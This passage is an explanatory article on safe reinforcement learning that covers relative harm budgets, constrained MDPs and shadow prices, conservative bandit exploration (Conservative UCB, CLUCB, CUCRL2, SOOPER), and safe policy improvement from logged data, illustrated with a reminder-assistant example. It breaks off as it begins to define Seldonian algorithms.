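# Setting harm budgets for AI agents relative to an existing policy

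## What is a harm budget, and what does it mean to set one relative to a baseline?

A harm budget is an upper limit on the harm that an AI agent may cause while it pursues its task. Researchers use harm budgets in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical feedback on its actions, for applications ranging from data-centre cooling to chatbots. A common way to set the budget is to measure the harm that the existing system causes and allow its replacement that much or slightly more. This limit is relative, and the rule that the existing system follows is called the baseline policy. The alternative is an absolute limit, which is set without reference to any existing system, for instance by asking users how much harm they would tolerate.

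In an invented example, an assistant reminds people about their tasks, and its current policy causes 2.0 unwanted interruptions per user per week. The developer wants to train a replacement that helps users finish more tasks, and allows it 10% more interruptions than the current policy, so the limit is 2.2. A study of the same users suggests a limit of 1.0. A replacement that causes 1.8 interruptions would meet the developer's limit while exceeding the study's by 80%.

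Real notification systems use caps of this kind. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) describes a system with a daily limit on push notifications per user that varies by user type. *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (2022) explains how to maximise user visits while capping the total number of notifications sent. Both limit the number of notifications, which is easier to count than the number people did not want.

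### Policies, rewards and costs

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action the agent could take in each situation, or "state". After each action, the agent receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task, and a cost, a number that measures harm. For the reminder assistant, the state might include the time of day and the list of overdue tasks, and the actions are to send a reminder or to wait. Each task finished on time earns a reward of 1, and each unwanted interruption has a cost of 1.

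Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard way of putting these pieces together, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which they trace to a 1999 work by Eitan Altman. Write $J(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ collects on average, and $J_c(\pi)$ for the total cost it runs up on average. The problem is then

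$$\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $d$ is the harm budget. (Many versions also discount, so that rewards and costs in the distant future count for less. A problem can also have several kinds of cost, each with its own limit.) For the assistant, $J_c$ is the expected number of unwanted interruptions per user in a week, and $d$ is 2.2 or 1.0.

The budget limits expected harm, so it covers risks as well as realised harm, but it does not cap the harm in any single run. Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024), in *Threshold UCT*, point out that a 50/50 gamble which costs $C$ when lost adds at least $C/2$ to a policy's expected cost, whichever way the gamble turns out. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that a CMDP usually tolerates some positive average cost, which makes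 it a poor fit for harms that should never happen, such as collisions. Unwanted reminders are a much better fit, since a few of them are tolerable and the question is how many.

### The multiplier as a price

Suppose the developer has found two promising rules for the assistant. A cautious rule finishes 10 tasks a week and causes 0.6 unwanted interruptions, while a pushy rule finishes 13 and causes 3.0. With a budget of 1.0 interruptions a week, the cautious rule leaves some of the budget unused and the pushy rule exceeds it. If the assistant follows the pushy rule in one week out of six, chosen at random, and the cautious rule otherwise, it averages exactly 1.0 interruptions and 10.5 tasks a week. With a budget of 2.2, it can follow the pushy rule two weeks in three and average 12 tasks. Optimal policies in CMDPs often randomise like this because no single rule uses the budget exactly.

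Most algorithms reach such a solution by putting a price on harm. They replace the constrained problem with a single expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda \,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed $\lambda$, maximising this expression is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward $r - \lambda c$, so each unit of harm reduces the agent's reward by $\lambda$. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the policy's harm is above $d$ and lowers it (never below zero) while the harm is below $d$. In the reminder example, $\lambda$ settles at 1.25 tasks per interruption. At that value the cautious rule scores $10 - 1.25 \times 0.6 = 9.25$ and the pushy rule scores $13 - 1.25 \times 3.0 = 9.25$, so the two tie and any mixture of them is optimal. If $\lambda$ were lower, the agent would always be pushy, and if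 it were higher, always cautious.

The same number has a second meaning, which economists call a shadow price. If $V^*(d)$ is the best reward achievable within budget $d$, then at the optimum

$$\frac{\partial V^*}{\partial d} = \lambda^*.$$

Each additional unit of budget raises reward by $\lambda^*$. Increasing the budget from 1.0 to 2.2 allows 1.2 more interruptions and adds $1.2 \times 1.25 = 1.5$ tasks, raising the total from 10.5 to 12. This rate depends on the current budget. If the only way to go below 0.6 interruptions is to mix in weeks of complete silence, in which users finish 6 tasks, then each interruption avoided in that range means about 6.7 fewer finished tasks.

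*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain et al., 2019) proves that the penalized problem and the constrained problem have the same optimal value if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). The proof shows that the best achievable reward is a concave function of the budget, so each additional unit of budget adds at most as much reward as the one before.

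*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulated factory that maximises profit under a cap on carbon emissions and can run on cheap dirty energy or expensive clean energy. With a budget of 31.35 tons, the best policy earns 186.4, compared with 273.0 without a cap, and the exact shadow price is 1.20 per ton. A learning algorithm that had to find this price by trial settled on a multiplier of about 1.40, and its emissions averaged 28.44 tons. Even in a problem this small, the multiplier from a training run is therefore a rough estimate of the true price.

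### Where the limit comes from

The mathematics so far does not determine $d$. Kushwaha and colleagues define it as "a specified threshold", and Kurečka and colleagues list it among the inputs to the problem. Ganai and colleagues describe it as "manually chosen" and add that choosing it often takes much tuning and prior knowledge of the environment. In *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) say the major limitation of the whole setting is the assumption that thresholds are known in advance.

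The shadow price does not fill the gap, because it only gives the exchange rate between harm and reward at a chosen budget, such as 1.25 finished tasks per unwanted interruption. Whether 1.25 finished tasks are worth an interruption depends on the people being interrupted. A developer could set the price directly instead of a budget, but would then have to decide before training how many finished tasks are worth an interruption.

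In the carbon example, the budget is 30% of what the factory would emit under the most profitable unconstrained policy. Nobody in the example is running that policy, and the survey gives no reason for choosing 30% rather than 20% or 50%, which shows that a limit can have little connection to anything outside the model. In published experiments, researchers often set limits just to keep a benchmark informative, as when *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) sets thresholds task by task.

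### Four forms of limit

The baseline policy has expected cost $C_b$. An absolute limit is a fixed number, $d = A$. A proportional limit allows a percentage on top of the baseline, $d = (1+\alpha)\,C_b$, and an additive limit allows a fixed amount on top, $d = C_b + \zeta$. The allowance, $\alpha$ or $\zeta$, is called the slack.

*Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses both kinds of slack in one formula. After $h$ rounds, the agent's total cost may be at most $(1+\alpha)$ times what the baseline's would have been, plus $h$ times a constant $b$. (The paper's symbol for $\alpha$ is $\lambda$.) This constraint is much stricter than a CMDP's because it has to hold at every round of every run, while a CMDP constrains only the average.

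With a baseline of 2.0, a 10% slack and an additive slack of 0.2 give the same limit for the reminder assistant. They come apart for other baselines:

| Baseline's unwanted interruptions per week | Absolute limit (A = 1.0) | Proportional limit (α = 10%) | Additive limit (ζ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 6.0 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

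A proportional slack grows with the harm of the baseline, so the most harmful existing systems get the largest allowance for further harm. It is also zero when the baseline is harmless. An additive slack avoids both effects, but whoever sets it has to know how much 0.2 of an interruption matters to users, which is already partly an absolute judgement.

All of these limits apply to an average, which can hide severe harm to a few users. Suppose the baseline interrupts every user exactly twice a week, and a replacement interrupts 99 users out of 100 once and the remaining user 101 times. The average is still 2.0, so the replacement meets any limit based on the baseline's mean, even with no slack. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for language models, where rare but severe outputs such as leaks of private data matter more than the mean.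 It compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference policy. It aims for first-order stochastic dominance, which requires that the new policy be no more likely than the reference policy to exceed any given level of harm. The replacement fails this test because it interrupts one user 101 times, while the baseline never interrupts anyone more than twice.

Full dominance is hard to train for, and many pairs of policies are not comparable under it. Chittepu and colleagues therefore train with a weaker requirement. They line up the two cost distributions from mildest to most severe, add up the gaps wherever the new policy does better, and require the sum to reach a minimum. This counts improvements without subtracting deteriorations. In the reminder example, the 99 users who do better contribute a gain of 0.99, which would satisfy a minimum of 0.9 despite the harm to the hundredth.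 The paper also proposes putting extra weight on the severe end of the distribution, which reduces the problem but requires someone to choose the weights.

### Floors on reward and ceilings on cost

Much of the literature on relative limits sets a minimum on reward and never mentions harm. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) describe a company that wants to try new website designs but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. Their learner must always have earned at least $(1-\alpha)$ of what the default design would have earned. In *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) use an additive version, in which expected reward may fall short of the baseline's by at most $\kappa$, and note that the problem is a special case of the CMDP.

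The translation is short. As Satija and colleagues remark, a cost is just a negative reward. If $c = -r$, then $J_c = -J$, and flipping the signs turns a floor into a ceiling:

$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_b) - \kappa \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_b) + \kappa.$$

So results about additive floors carry over directly to additive ceilings, but the effect of a percentage slack depends on what one counts. Suppose the assistant sends 20 reminders a week, of which 18 are welcome and 2 are unwanted. A 10% slack on unwanted reminders allows 2.2 of them. A 10% slack on welcome reminders allows their number to fall to 16.2, which leaves room for 3.8 unwanted ones if the assistant still sends 20. Both rules sound like "at most 10% worse than today", but the second permits nearly twice the current harm.

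The incentives also differ. In the website example, the company protects the same revenue it wants the learner to increase, so a better policy takes revenue further above the floor. A harm budget usually protects something the agent is not trying to improve, and the agent may be able to earn more reward by causing more harm, right up to the limit.

### Why start from the baseline, and why worry about it

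The first advantage of a relative limit is that the problem always has a solution. Kushwaha and colleagues have to assume that some policy meets the limits, and with an absolute limit this can be false. If the assistant has to deliver certain appointment reminders, and those alone cause 1.2 unwanted interruptions a week, no permitted policy can meet a limit of 1.0. With a relative limit and a slack of zero or more, the baseline always meets the limit, because its cost cannot exceed its own cost plus the slack. Satija and colleagues rely on this to show that their optimisation problem is always solvable. The developer does not need to know what else is achievable, and can keep the existing policy if training finds nothing better.

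Positive slack also ensures that Slater's condition holds, because the baseline's harm is then strictly below the limit. With zero slack, the baseline's harm equals the limit, so the guarantee behind the shadow price depends on there being another, less harmful policy.

The first worry is that the baseline meets the limit because the limit treats its harm as acceptable, when 2.0 interruptions a week may already be too many. If the user study is right, the current assistant causes twice the harm it should, and a replacement at 2.2 would make things worse while still meeting the limit. The slack is also unlikely to remain unused as a safety margin. Whenever the shadow price is above zero, allowing more harm makes more reward possible, so an optimal policy uses the entire budget. In the two-rule example, the developer who sets the limit at 2.2 gets an assistant that causes 2.2 interruptions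 a week. Whether such limits entrench the baseline's harm depends on how people choose the baseline and how often they replace it.

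## How can an agent explore without doing much worse than the existing policy?

A harm budget is harder to apply to an agent that learns on the job than to a finished policy, because the agent has to try actions before it knows how harmful they are. The reminder assistant cannot learn whether users welcome evening reminders without sending some, but if it tries everything freely, it may cause far more unwanted interruptions in its first month than the policy it replaces. Conservative exploration methods address this by allowing an experiment only when the agent's running total would stay close to the existing policy's even if the experiment went badly.

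### Arms, regret and the running budget

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit. In each round the learner picks one of several actions, or "arms", and sees only that arm's reward. In the version that Wu and colleagues study, arm 0 is the default (what the company does now) and arms 1 to $K$ are untested alternatives. Arm $i$ has a mean reward $\mu_i$ between 0 and 1, which the learner must estimate from noisy samples. The learner's regret over $n$ rounds is the expected total reward from always picking the best arm minus the expected total reward from its own choices. A good learner keeps regret to the order of $\sqrt{n}$, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero, but most of its losses come early, when it knows little about any arm.

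The conservative constraint limits those early losses. If $I_s$ is the arm played in round $s$, then

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{I_s} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t \qquad \text{for every round } t .$$

The running budget $Z_t$ is the left side minus the right side, and the constraint holds as long as $Z_t$ never falls below zero. Each default round adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to the budget, while playing an arm with a mean below $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$ reduces it.

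In the paper's simulations, the default has a mean reward of 0.5, one alternative has 0.6 and the other three have 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the learner must average at least 0.45 per round. A default round adds 0.05 to its margin above that minimum, a pull of the 0.6 arm adds 0.15, and a pull of a 0.4 arm subtracts 0.05. A learner that knew these means could offset each pull of a 0.4 arm with one default round, but the actual learner has to discover them and must assume the worst plausible values until it does.

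### Conservative UCB, step by step

The paper's algorithm builds on UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), a standard bandit method. UCB computes a range that probably contains each arm's mean and plays the arm whose range reaches highest. An arm can reach high because it has done well or because the learner has hardly tried it, so the rule mixes exploration with exploitation. Conservative UCB adds a check before each pull:

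1. Compute a confidence interval for each arm, with a lower end $\lambda_i$ that never goes below zero.
2. Take as the candidate the arm with the highest upper end.
3. Compute what the budget would be after playing the candidate if every alternative arm, in this round and all earlier ones, were only as good as the lower end of its interval.
4. Play the candidate if that figure is zero or more. Otherwise play the default.

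If all the intervals contain the true means, the real budget is at least as large as the figure in step 3, so the constraint holds. Wu and colleagues choose the intervals so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, they all contain the true means in every round. The designer picks $\delta$. The guarantee covers mean rewards, so bad luck can still push the rewards actually received below the floor.

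In round 1 of the example, the learner knows nothing about the alternatives, so the lower bounds on their rewards are zero. Playing one would raise the floor by 0.45 but add nothing to the pessimistic total, so the check fails. After nine default rounds the budget is $9 \times 0.05 = 0.45$, just enough for the first experiment in round 10.

One sample barely narrows an interval. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the paper's tighter interval formula keeps the lower end for the 0.6 arm at zero for roughly its first 50 pulls, and until then every pull requires nine default rounds. These rounds are required even though the arm is better than the default, because there are not yet enough samples to show it. Once the lower end rises, the algorithm also recalculates the credit for all the earlier pulls, so the budget recovers quickly.

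With zero slack, a default round adds nothing to the budget for experiments, so the learner can never run its first one. A rule that forbids doing any worse than the baseline, even briefly, therefore prevents this kind of learning.

### The price of caution

Wu and colleagues compare their algorithm with a naive one they call BudgetFirst, which plays the default until it has saved enough to cover the worst total loss that ordinary UCB could incur, and then runs ordinary UCB. Its regret in the worst case is of order

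$$\frac{1}{\alpha\mu_0}\sqrt{Kn\log\left(\frac{\log n}{\delta}\right)},$$

so safety multiplies the regret by $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 20 in the example. Leaving out constant factors, BudgetFirst would need about 13,500 default rounds before its first experiment, and the simulated run lasts only 10,000.

The bound for Conservative UCB is of order

$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ grows only logarithmically with $n$. The first term is what UCB pays without any constraint. The second is the price of safety, and here it is added instead of multiplied. If the run becomes four times as long, the first term roughly doubles while the second hardly changes, so over a long enough run caution costs almost nothing per round. The price is lower still when the default is close to the best arm and the alternatives are clearly bad, because the learner soon discards them and loses little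 while playing the default.

No algorithm can avoid this extra regret altogether. The paper proves that any method that keeps its expected reward above the floor will, on some set of arms, have an expected regret of at least about $\sqrt{Kn}/7.2$ or $K/(51.5\,\alpha\mu_0)$, whichever is larger, provided the default's mean is not too close to 0 or 1. Conservative UCB is within a logarithmic factor of this bound. The bound applies even if the constraint has to hold only at the end of the run, so enforcing it every round adds no regret in the worst case. It did add regret in the simulations, where Unbalanced MOSS, which protects only the final total, had low regret because it explored early, but broke the floor in early rounds.

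If the default's mean $\mu_0$ is not given in advance, the algorithm can estimate it along with the other means and set the floor using the upper end of the estimated range. The order of the regret stays the same. In simulations, with results averaged over about 4,000 runs per setting, this version did only slightly worse than the version given $\mu_0$. Regret rose as $\alpha$ approached zero, and with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.1, its long-run average came close to that of unconstrained UCB.

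All of this assumes that each arm's mean stays fixed. If rewards can follow any pattern, including one an adversary picks, the term that the safety constraint adds to the paper's bound rises to order $KL^2/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could lower it. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) describes a later result by Müller and colleagues in which the expected loss relative to the baseline stays constant even against an adversary. That result requires the baseline to play every action with positive probability, so that following it also produces information about the alternatives.

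### The same rule for costs

For a harm budget the floor becomes a ceiling. If the baseline costs $c_0$ per round, the running budget is

$$Z_t = (1+\alpha)\,c_0\,t - \sum_{s=1}^{t} c_{I_s},$$

where $c_i$ is the mean cost of arm $i$. Each default round now adds $\alpha c_0$. Wu and colleagues work only with rewards, so the consequences that follow are an inference from their rule and not results of theirs.

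With 10% slack, a baseline that costs 0.5 per round leaves 0.05 to spare each time the agent follows it, while a baseline that costs 0.01 leaves 0.001. Suppose an experiment exceeds the round's allowance by 0.1. The first agent can pay for it with 2 default rounds, and the second needs 100. The difference is greater for an untested action if costs range from 0 to 1, because the agent has to assume a cost of 1:

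| Baseline cost per round | Saved per default round (α = 10%) | Default rounds to cover an excess of 0.1 | Default rounds before a first untested action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 89 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 100 | 989 |
| 0 | 0 | never possible | never possible |

Proportional slack gives agents that replace harmful systems the most room to experiment, and agents that replace nearly harmless ones almost none. Whether replacing a harmful system should earn an agent that room is a moral question, discussed later. The proof of the regret bound depends on how much the agent saves per default round, so for costs the safety constraint adds regret of order $KL/(\alpha c_0)$. This added regret is 50 times higher for a baseline cost of 0.01 than for 0.5. Finding a less harmful action helps the agent with the 0.01 baseline only a little, since even a completely harmless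 action saves just 0.011 per round.

A fixed allowance removes the problem at the bottom of the table. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) gives the learner a reserve $R_0$ at the start, in addition to the proportional slack. When outcomes are measured as costs, a reserve of 0.5 would cover five experiments that each exceed the proportional slack by 0.1, whatever the baseline's cost.

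The rule also requires a default that the agent can return to. In *SHPRR* (2026), the learner can never play the incumbent, but it must find the best arm while keeping its total shortfall against the incumbent within a limit. Its budget recovers only when a pull earns more than the incumbent's mean, so it cannot build up budget by waiting.

A cumulative budget limits average harm, so it can hide heavy harm to a few users. The reminder assistant's old policy causes 2 interruptions per user per week, so 10% slack allows an average of 2.2. Each user on the old policy leaves 0.2 of this allowance unused, so 19 of them can offset a trial that causes one other user 6 interruptions in a week. The average over all 20 is exactly 2.2, but that one user gets three times the usual number. Stage-wise constraints prevent this by applying the limit at every step. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear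 Bandits* (2025) requires the guaranteed fraction of the baseline's performance in each round, so unused allowance from earlier rounds cannot offset a bad one. This protects each user better, but the learner can take only actions it can already show are nearly as good as the baseline.

In Wu and colleagues' problem, the constraint stops mattering once the learner has found the best arm. A harm budget measures something other than reward, so the most rewarding action may stay over the limit however much the agent learns. If that action causes 0.6 units of harm per round and the allowance is 0.55, each use exceeds the allowance by 0.05, and the agent has to alternate it with the default forever. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023) draw the same distinction in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, noting that conservative exploration constrains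 the learning process, while a CMDP constrains the optimal policy itself. The result that caution reduces reward only slightly in the long run therefore applies, under a harm budget, to the reward lost during learning, and the budget may go on reducing reward after learning ends.

### More situations and tighter checks

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to situations that change from round to round, as they do in real systems. The baseline can choose differently in each situation. Each available action has a list of $d$ features, such as the time of day and the type of task, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them. The paper's algorithm, CLUCB, keeps a set of weights that are plausible given the data, and plays the most promising action only if the constraint would hold under the worst weights in the set.

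The learner does not have to test each action from scratch, because every observation gives it information about all actions with similar features. Its regret over $T$ rounds has one part of order $d\sqrt{T}$ (up to logarithms), which unconstrained learning would also incur, and another part, due to the safety constraint, that does not grow with $T$. The bound on the number of baseline rounds falls as the baseline gets worse relative to the best action, since experiments then more often earn at least as much reward as the baseline would have.

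In practice, these algorithms are often more cautious than the constraint requires. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon et al., 2020) simulated a version of Conservative UCB that could evaluate the constraint exactly, and it had almost the same regret as unconstrained UCB. The ordinary version had much higher regret, so most of the extra regret came from loose estimates of the budget rather than from the constraint itself.

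CLUCB2, an improved algorithm, estimates its past performance from the rewards it has received and allows only for the random error in their sum. That error does not grow with the number of features. CLUCB2 also picks the most promising of all the actions that pass the safety check, whereas the older methods go straight to the baseline if their first choice fails. The order of the regret bound stays the same, but CLUCB2 did better in synthetic and real-world tests. A variant checks the constraint only at set times, as a manager might every few days. The less often it checks, the closer its regret comes to that of unconstrained learning, but performance may fall below the required level between checks.

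The agent can also be too cautious when the baseline's performance is uncertain as well. Cheng points out that comparing the new action's worst case with the baseline's best case can count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose the new action is identical to the baseline, and their shared mean is between 0.4 and 0.6. With 10% slack, this comparison gives $0.4 - 0.9 \times 0.6 = -0.14$, so the agent rejects the action. But the true margin is 10% of the shared mean, which is at least 0.04. Cheng's method instead bounds the difference between the two directly.

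Cheng tested this in simulations with 5% slack. Each learner started with 20 past observations and then acted for 200 rounds. When the past data covered a variety of actions, the learner using the separate comparison fell back on the baseline in 88.2% of rounds, while the one bounding the difference did so in 19.4%. A third version, which also re-evaluated its earlier decisions as evidence accumulated, did so in only 0.5%. None of the three broke the constraint.

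When all the past data came from the baseline, however, bounding the difference barely helped. The fallback rate was still 91.8%, and only re-evaluation lowered it, to 12.1%. Long experience with an existing policy gives the learner a precise estimate of that policy but very little information about the alternatives, which is also the main obstacle to learning from logged data alone. Cheng's simulations used exactly linear rewards that never changed, so fallback rates may be higher in real systems.

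Many systems learn from comparisons, such as which of two displayed items a user prefers, instead of numerical rewards. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) shows that applying CLUCB directly to such data can produce regret that grows in proportion to time, so the learner's average loss per round does not shrink toward zero. The paper's algorithms avoid this by estimating the gaps in value between items and by learning from the comparisons they make even when they fall back on the baseline.

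### When returning to the baseline is not enough

In a bandit, the learner's past actions don't affect how well the baseline policy performs, but in reinforcement learning, actions change the state and may lead to one where even the baseline does badly. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore warn that following the baseline may not immediately rebuild the budget. For example, an assistant that has annoyed a user for a month cannot restore the old interruption rate just by returning to the baseline, because the user may now dismiss reminders that were once welcome.

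Even stating the constraint becomes difficult. Garcelon and colleagues require the sequence of policies the agent actually ran to have an expected total reward of at least $(1-\alpha)$ times what the baseline would have earned from the same starting state. This is a compromise between two alternatives. One compares the rewards the agent actually received with those the baseline would have received, but the optimal policy could fail that test through bad luck, and allowing for luck would take an extra slack of order $\sqrt{t}$, which gets looser over time. The other averages over everything the learning algorithm might have done, but the agent sees only one run and cannot estimate that average well.

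The CUCRL2 algorithm works in episodes. At the start of each episode, it uses all its data to form a set of plausible models of the environment and finds the policy that would do best under the most favourable model. It then estimates the reward of that policy, and of the exploratory policies it ran earlier, under unfavourable models. It also subtracts an allowance for possible losses from changing policy, since the new policy may start from a poor state. If the total stays above the floor, the agent runs the new policy for the episode. Otherwise, it runs the baseline.

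The regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, the same as for the unconstrained method. But the number of steps spent on the baseline can also grow like $\sqrt{T}$, whereas in a bandit it hardly grows. When the environment resets after a fixed number of steps, the problem is much closer to a bandit, and the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

In a simulated stock-keeping problem, the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy earned 0.603. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 never broke the constraint at any slack tested. The unconstrained learner broke it often during the first 15,000 steps, especially when the slack was small.

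These guarantees assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that under any policy the agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time. They therefore don't cover environments where permanent damage is possible. For example, a patient's death would violate the assumption, as would a user uninstalling the assistant and never coming back. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether conservative exploration without resets needs this assumption.

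CUCRL2 also needs an explicit model of the environment, which is practical only for small problems. Daoudi and colleagues avoid the model by reweighting past episodes according to how likely the new policy would have been to produce them. This lets them check the constraint in problems with continuous states and actions, and the regret from baseline episodes still grows only logarithmically. The guarantee requires the candidate policies to overlap enough for past episodes to be informative, so it doesn't cover a policy that behaves in an entirely new way.

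### Exploring from a safe prior policy

A method from 2026 uses the existing policy as an emergency exit inside each episode. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a cautious "prior" policy, which may come from a simulator or from old data, and a fixed harm budget $d$ for each episode. Their algorithm, SOOPER, learns a model of the environment that includes an estimate of its own uncertainty. Before each step, it adds up

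- the cost so far in the episode, and
- a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy to the end.

The sum gives less weight to costs further in the future, as in many CMDPs. If the sum is below $d$, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the agent switches to the prior policy. This check tests whether the agent could still get out safely after the next action, which a bandit budget does not consider.

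The agent plans its exploratory policy in simulation, using the learned model. A simulated episode ends as soon as the check would trigger, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that the prior policy would have earned from that point. This gives the agent a reason to avoid switching to the prior policy whenever it can safely do better. A bonus for visiting poorly understood states keeps it exploring. As the model improves, the pessimistic cost estimates fall and the check allows more exploration. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected cost stays within $d$ in every episode and the average regret per episode tends to zero.

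In five simulated tasks where the prior policy had trained under slightly wrong physics, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning and matched or beat every competing method that also stayed within it. In all five repetitions on a real remote-controlled race car that had to steer around tyres, SOOPER stayed within the budget during training and ended with about twice the prior policy's reward.

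The proofs require two things of the prior policy, and the consequences differ depending on which requirement is not met. The first is that the prior must itself meet the budget under every model of the environment that the agent initially considers plausible. Otherwise the safety guarantee is lost, because in an emergency the agent switches to a policy that exceeds the budget. SOOPER still kept to its budget in tests with random disturbances that were absent when the priors were trained. Wendl and colleagues attribute this to the priors being cautious enough to absorb the disturbances.

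The second condition is that, from every state, the prior must cause no more harm than the best policy that meets the budget. If only this condition fails, the agent remains safe but may never find that best policy. Suppose the budget is 10 and the best policy passes through a state where it has caused 5 units of harm and will cause 2 more. If the prior would cause 6 more from there, the total would be 11, so the check stops the agent from continuing on that path, however much data it has. Wendl and colleagues show that SOOPER then converges to the best policy that is safely reachable from the prior, so a poor prior permanently limits what the agent can learn.

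The reminder assistant's current policy causes 2.0 interruptions a week, so it meets the first demand under the relative limit of 2.2 and can serve as the prior, as long as the developer's estimate of that rate is sound. It exceeds the user study's absolute limit of 1.0, so under that limit the developer would need a gentler policy to fall back on, such as one that sends almost no reminders.

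## How can a new policy be shown from past data to be no more harmful than the old one?

The methods in the previous section learn by trying new actions on real users. A developer who cannot accept that can often use a long log of what the existing policy did and what happened next. Safe policy improvement means learning a new policy from such a log and showing, before anyone uses the new policy, that it is probably no worse than the one that produced the log.

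Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, write the requirement as

$$\Pr\bigl(J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_b) - \zeta\bigr) \ge 1-\delta ,$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted risk of being wrong and $\zeta$ is the amount by which the new policy may fall short. Flipping the signs gives the version for a harm budget, $\Pr(J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_b) + \zeta) \ge 1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\zeta = 0.2$, the developer of the reminder assistant can be 95% confident that the new policy causes at most 0.2 more unwanted interruptions a week than the old one. Despite the name, the requirement does not demand an improvement. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that $\zeta$ is a slack parameter, so a slightly worse policy also qualifies.

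The risk $\delta$ covers the chance that the log is misleading, but not bad luck after deployment, when harm can exceed the average $J_c$. The guarantee also assumes that users keep behaving as they did in the log.

The obvious approach, building a model of the environment from the log and finding the policy that does best in it, can produce a policy much worse than the baseline. Laroche and colleagues tried this on a simulated grid with 25 squares, repeating the experiment 100,000 times with fresh logs. The resulting policies beat the baseline on average, but fairly often they were catastrophic. The baseline took some actions so rarely that even a large log contained them only once or twice. If one of those attempts happened to go well, the model's estimate for that action was excellent, and the new policy chose it every time.

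### Testing a candidate on logged data

One remedy is to let any learning method propose a policy and then test the proposal statistically. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh published a method of this kind in 2015 under the name high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI). It has four steps:

1. Split the log into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find a candidate policy.
3. Use the second part to estimate the candidate's performance, with a margin for error.
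4. Adopt the candidate if even the pessimistic end of the estimate is as good as the baseline. Otherwise keep the baseline.

The split matters because a candidate chosen for doing well on some data will look too good on the same data.

Step 3 has to estimate how a candidate policy would perform from records of the old one. Importance sampling does this by weighting each recorded decision by how often the candidate would make it relative to the old policy. Suppose the old assistant sends an evening reminder with probability 0.2, and the second part of the log covers 1,000 evenings. The assistant sent 200 reminders on those evenings, of which 50 were unwanted, so it averaged 0.05 unwanted reminders per evening. A candidate that sends reminders with probability 0.1 would make each of those 200 decisions half as often, so each gets a weight of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The candidate's estimated average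 is 50 × 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.025 unwanted reminders per evening.

With 95% margins on each side, the candidate's harm is at most 0.031 and the baseline's is at least 0.039, so the candidate passes. A candidate that sends reminders with probability 0.18 would cause 10% less harm than the baseline, but it fails because its upper limit, 0.055, is above 0.039. When the slack is zero, a policy must be less harmful than the old one by some gap to pass, and the size of that gap depends on the amount of data.

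Importance sampling works poorly for long sequences of decisions. If each evening affects the next, the method has to weight whole weeks, and a week's weight is the product of its daily weights. If a candidate sends reminders with probability 0.6 and the old policy with probability 0.2, a week with seven reminders has a weight of $3^7 = 2{,}187$, and the old policy produces such a week about once in 78,000 weeks. A few unusual weeks can then dominate the estimate. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the amount of data these methods need grows exponentially with the number of steps. However, importance sampling needs no model of the environment, so it also works when the number of possible situations is unlimited.

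### Seldonian algorithms and the insulin experiment

Early versions of HCPI protected only the reward the learner was trying to maximise. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), let the user define the harm separately. They call an algorithm "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

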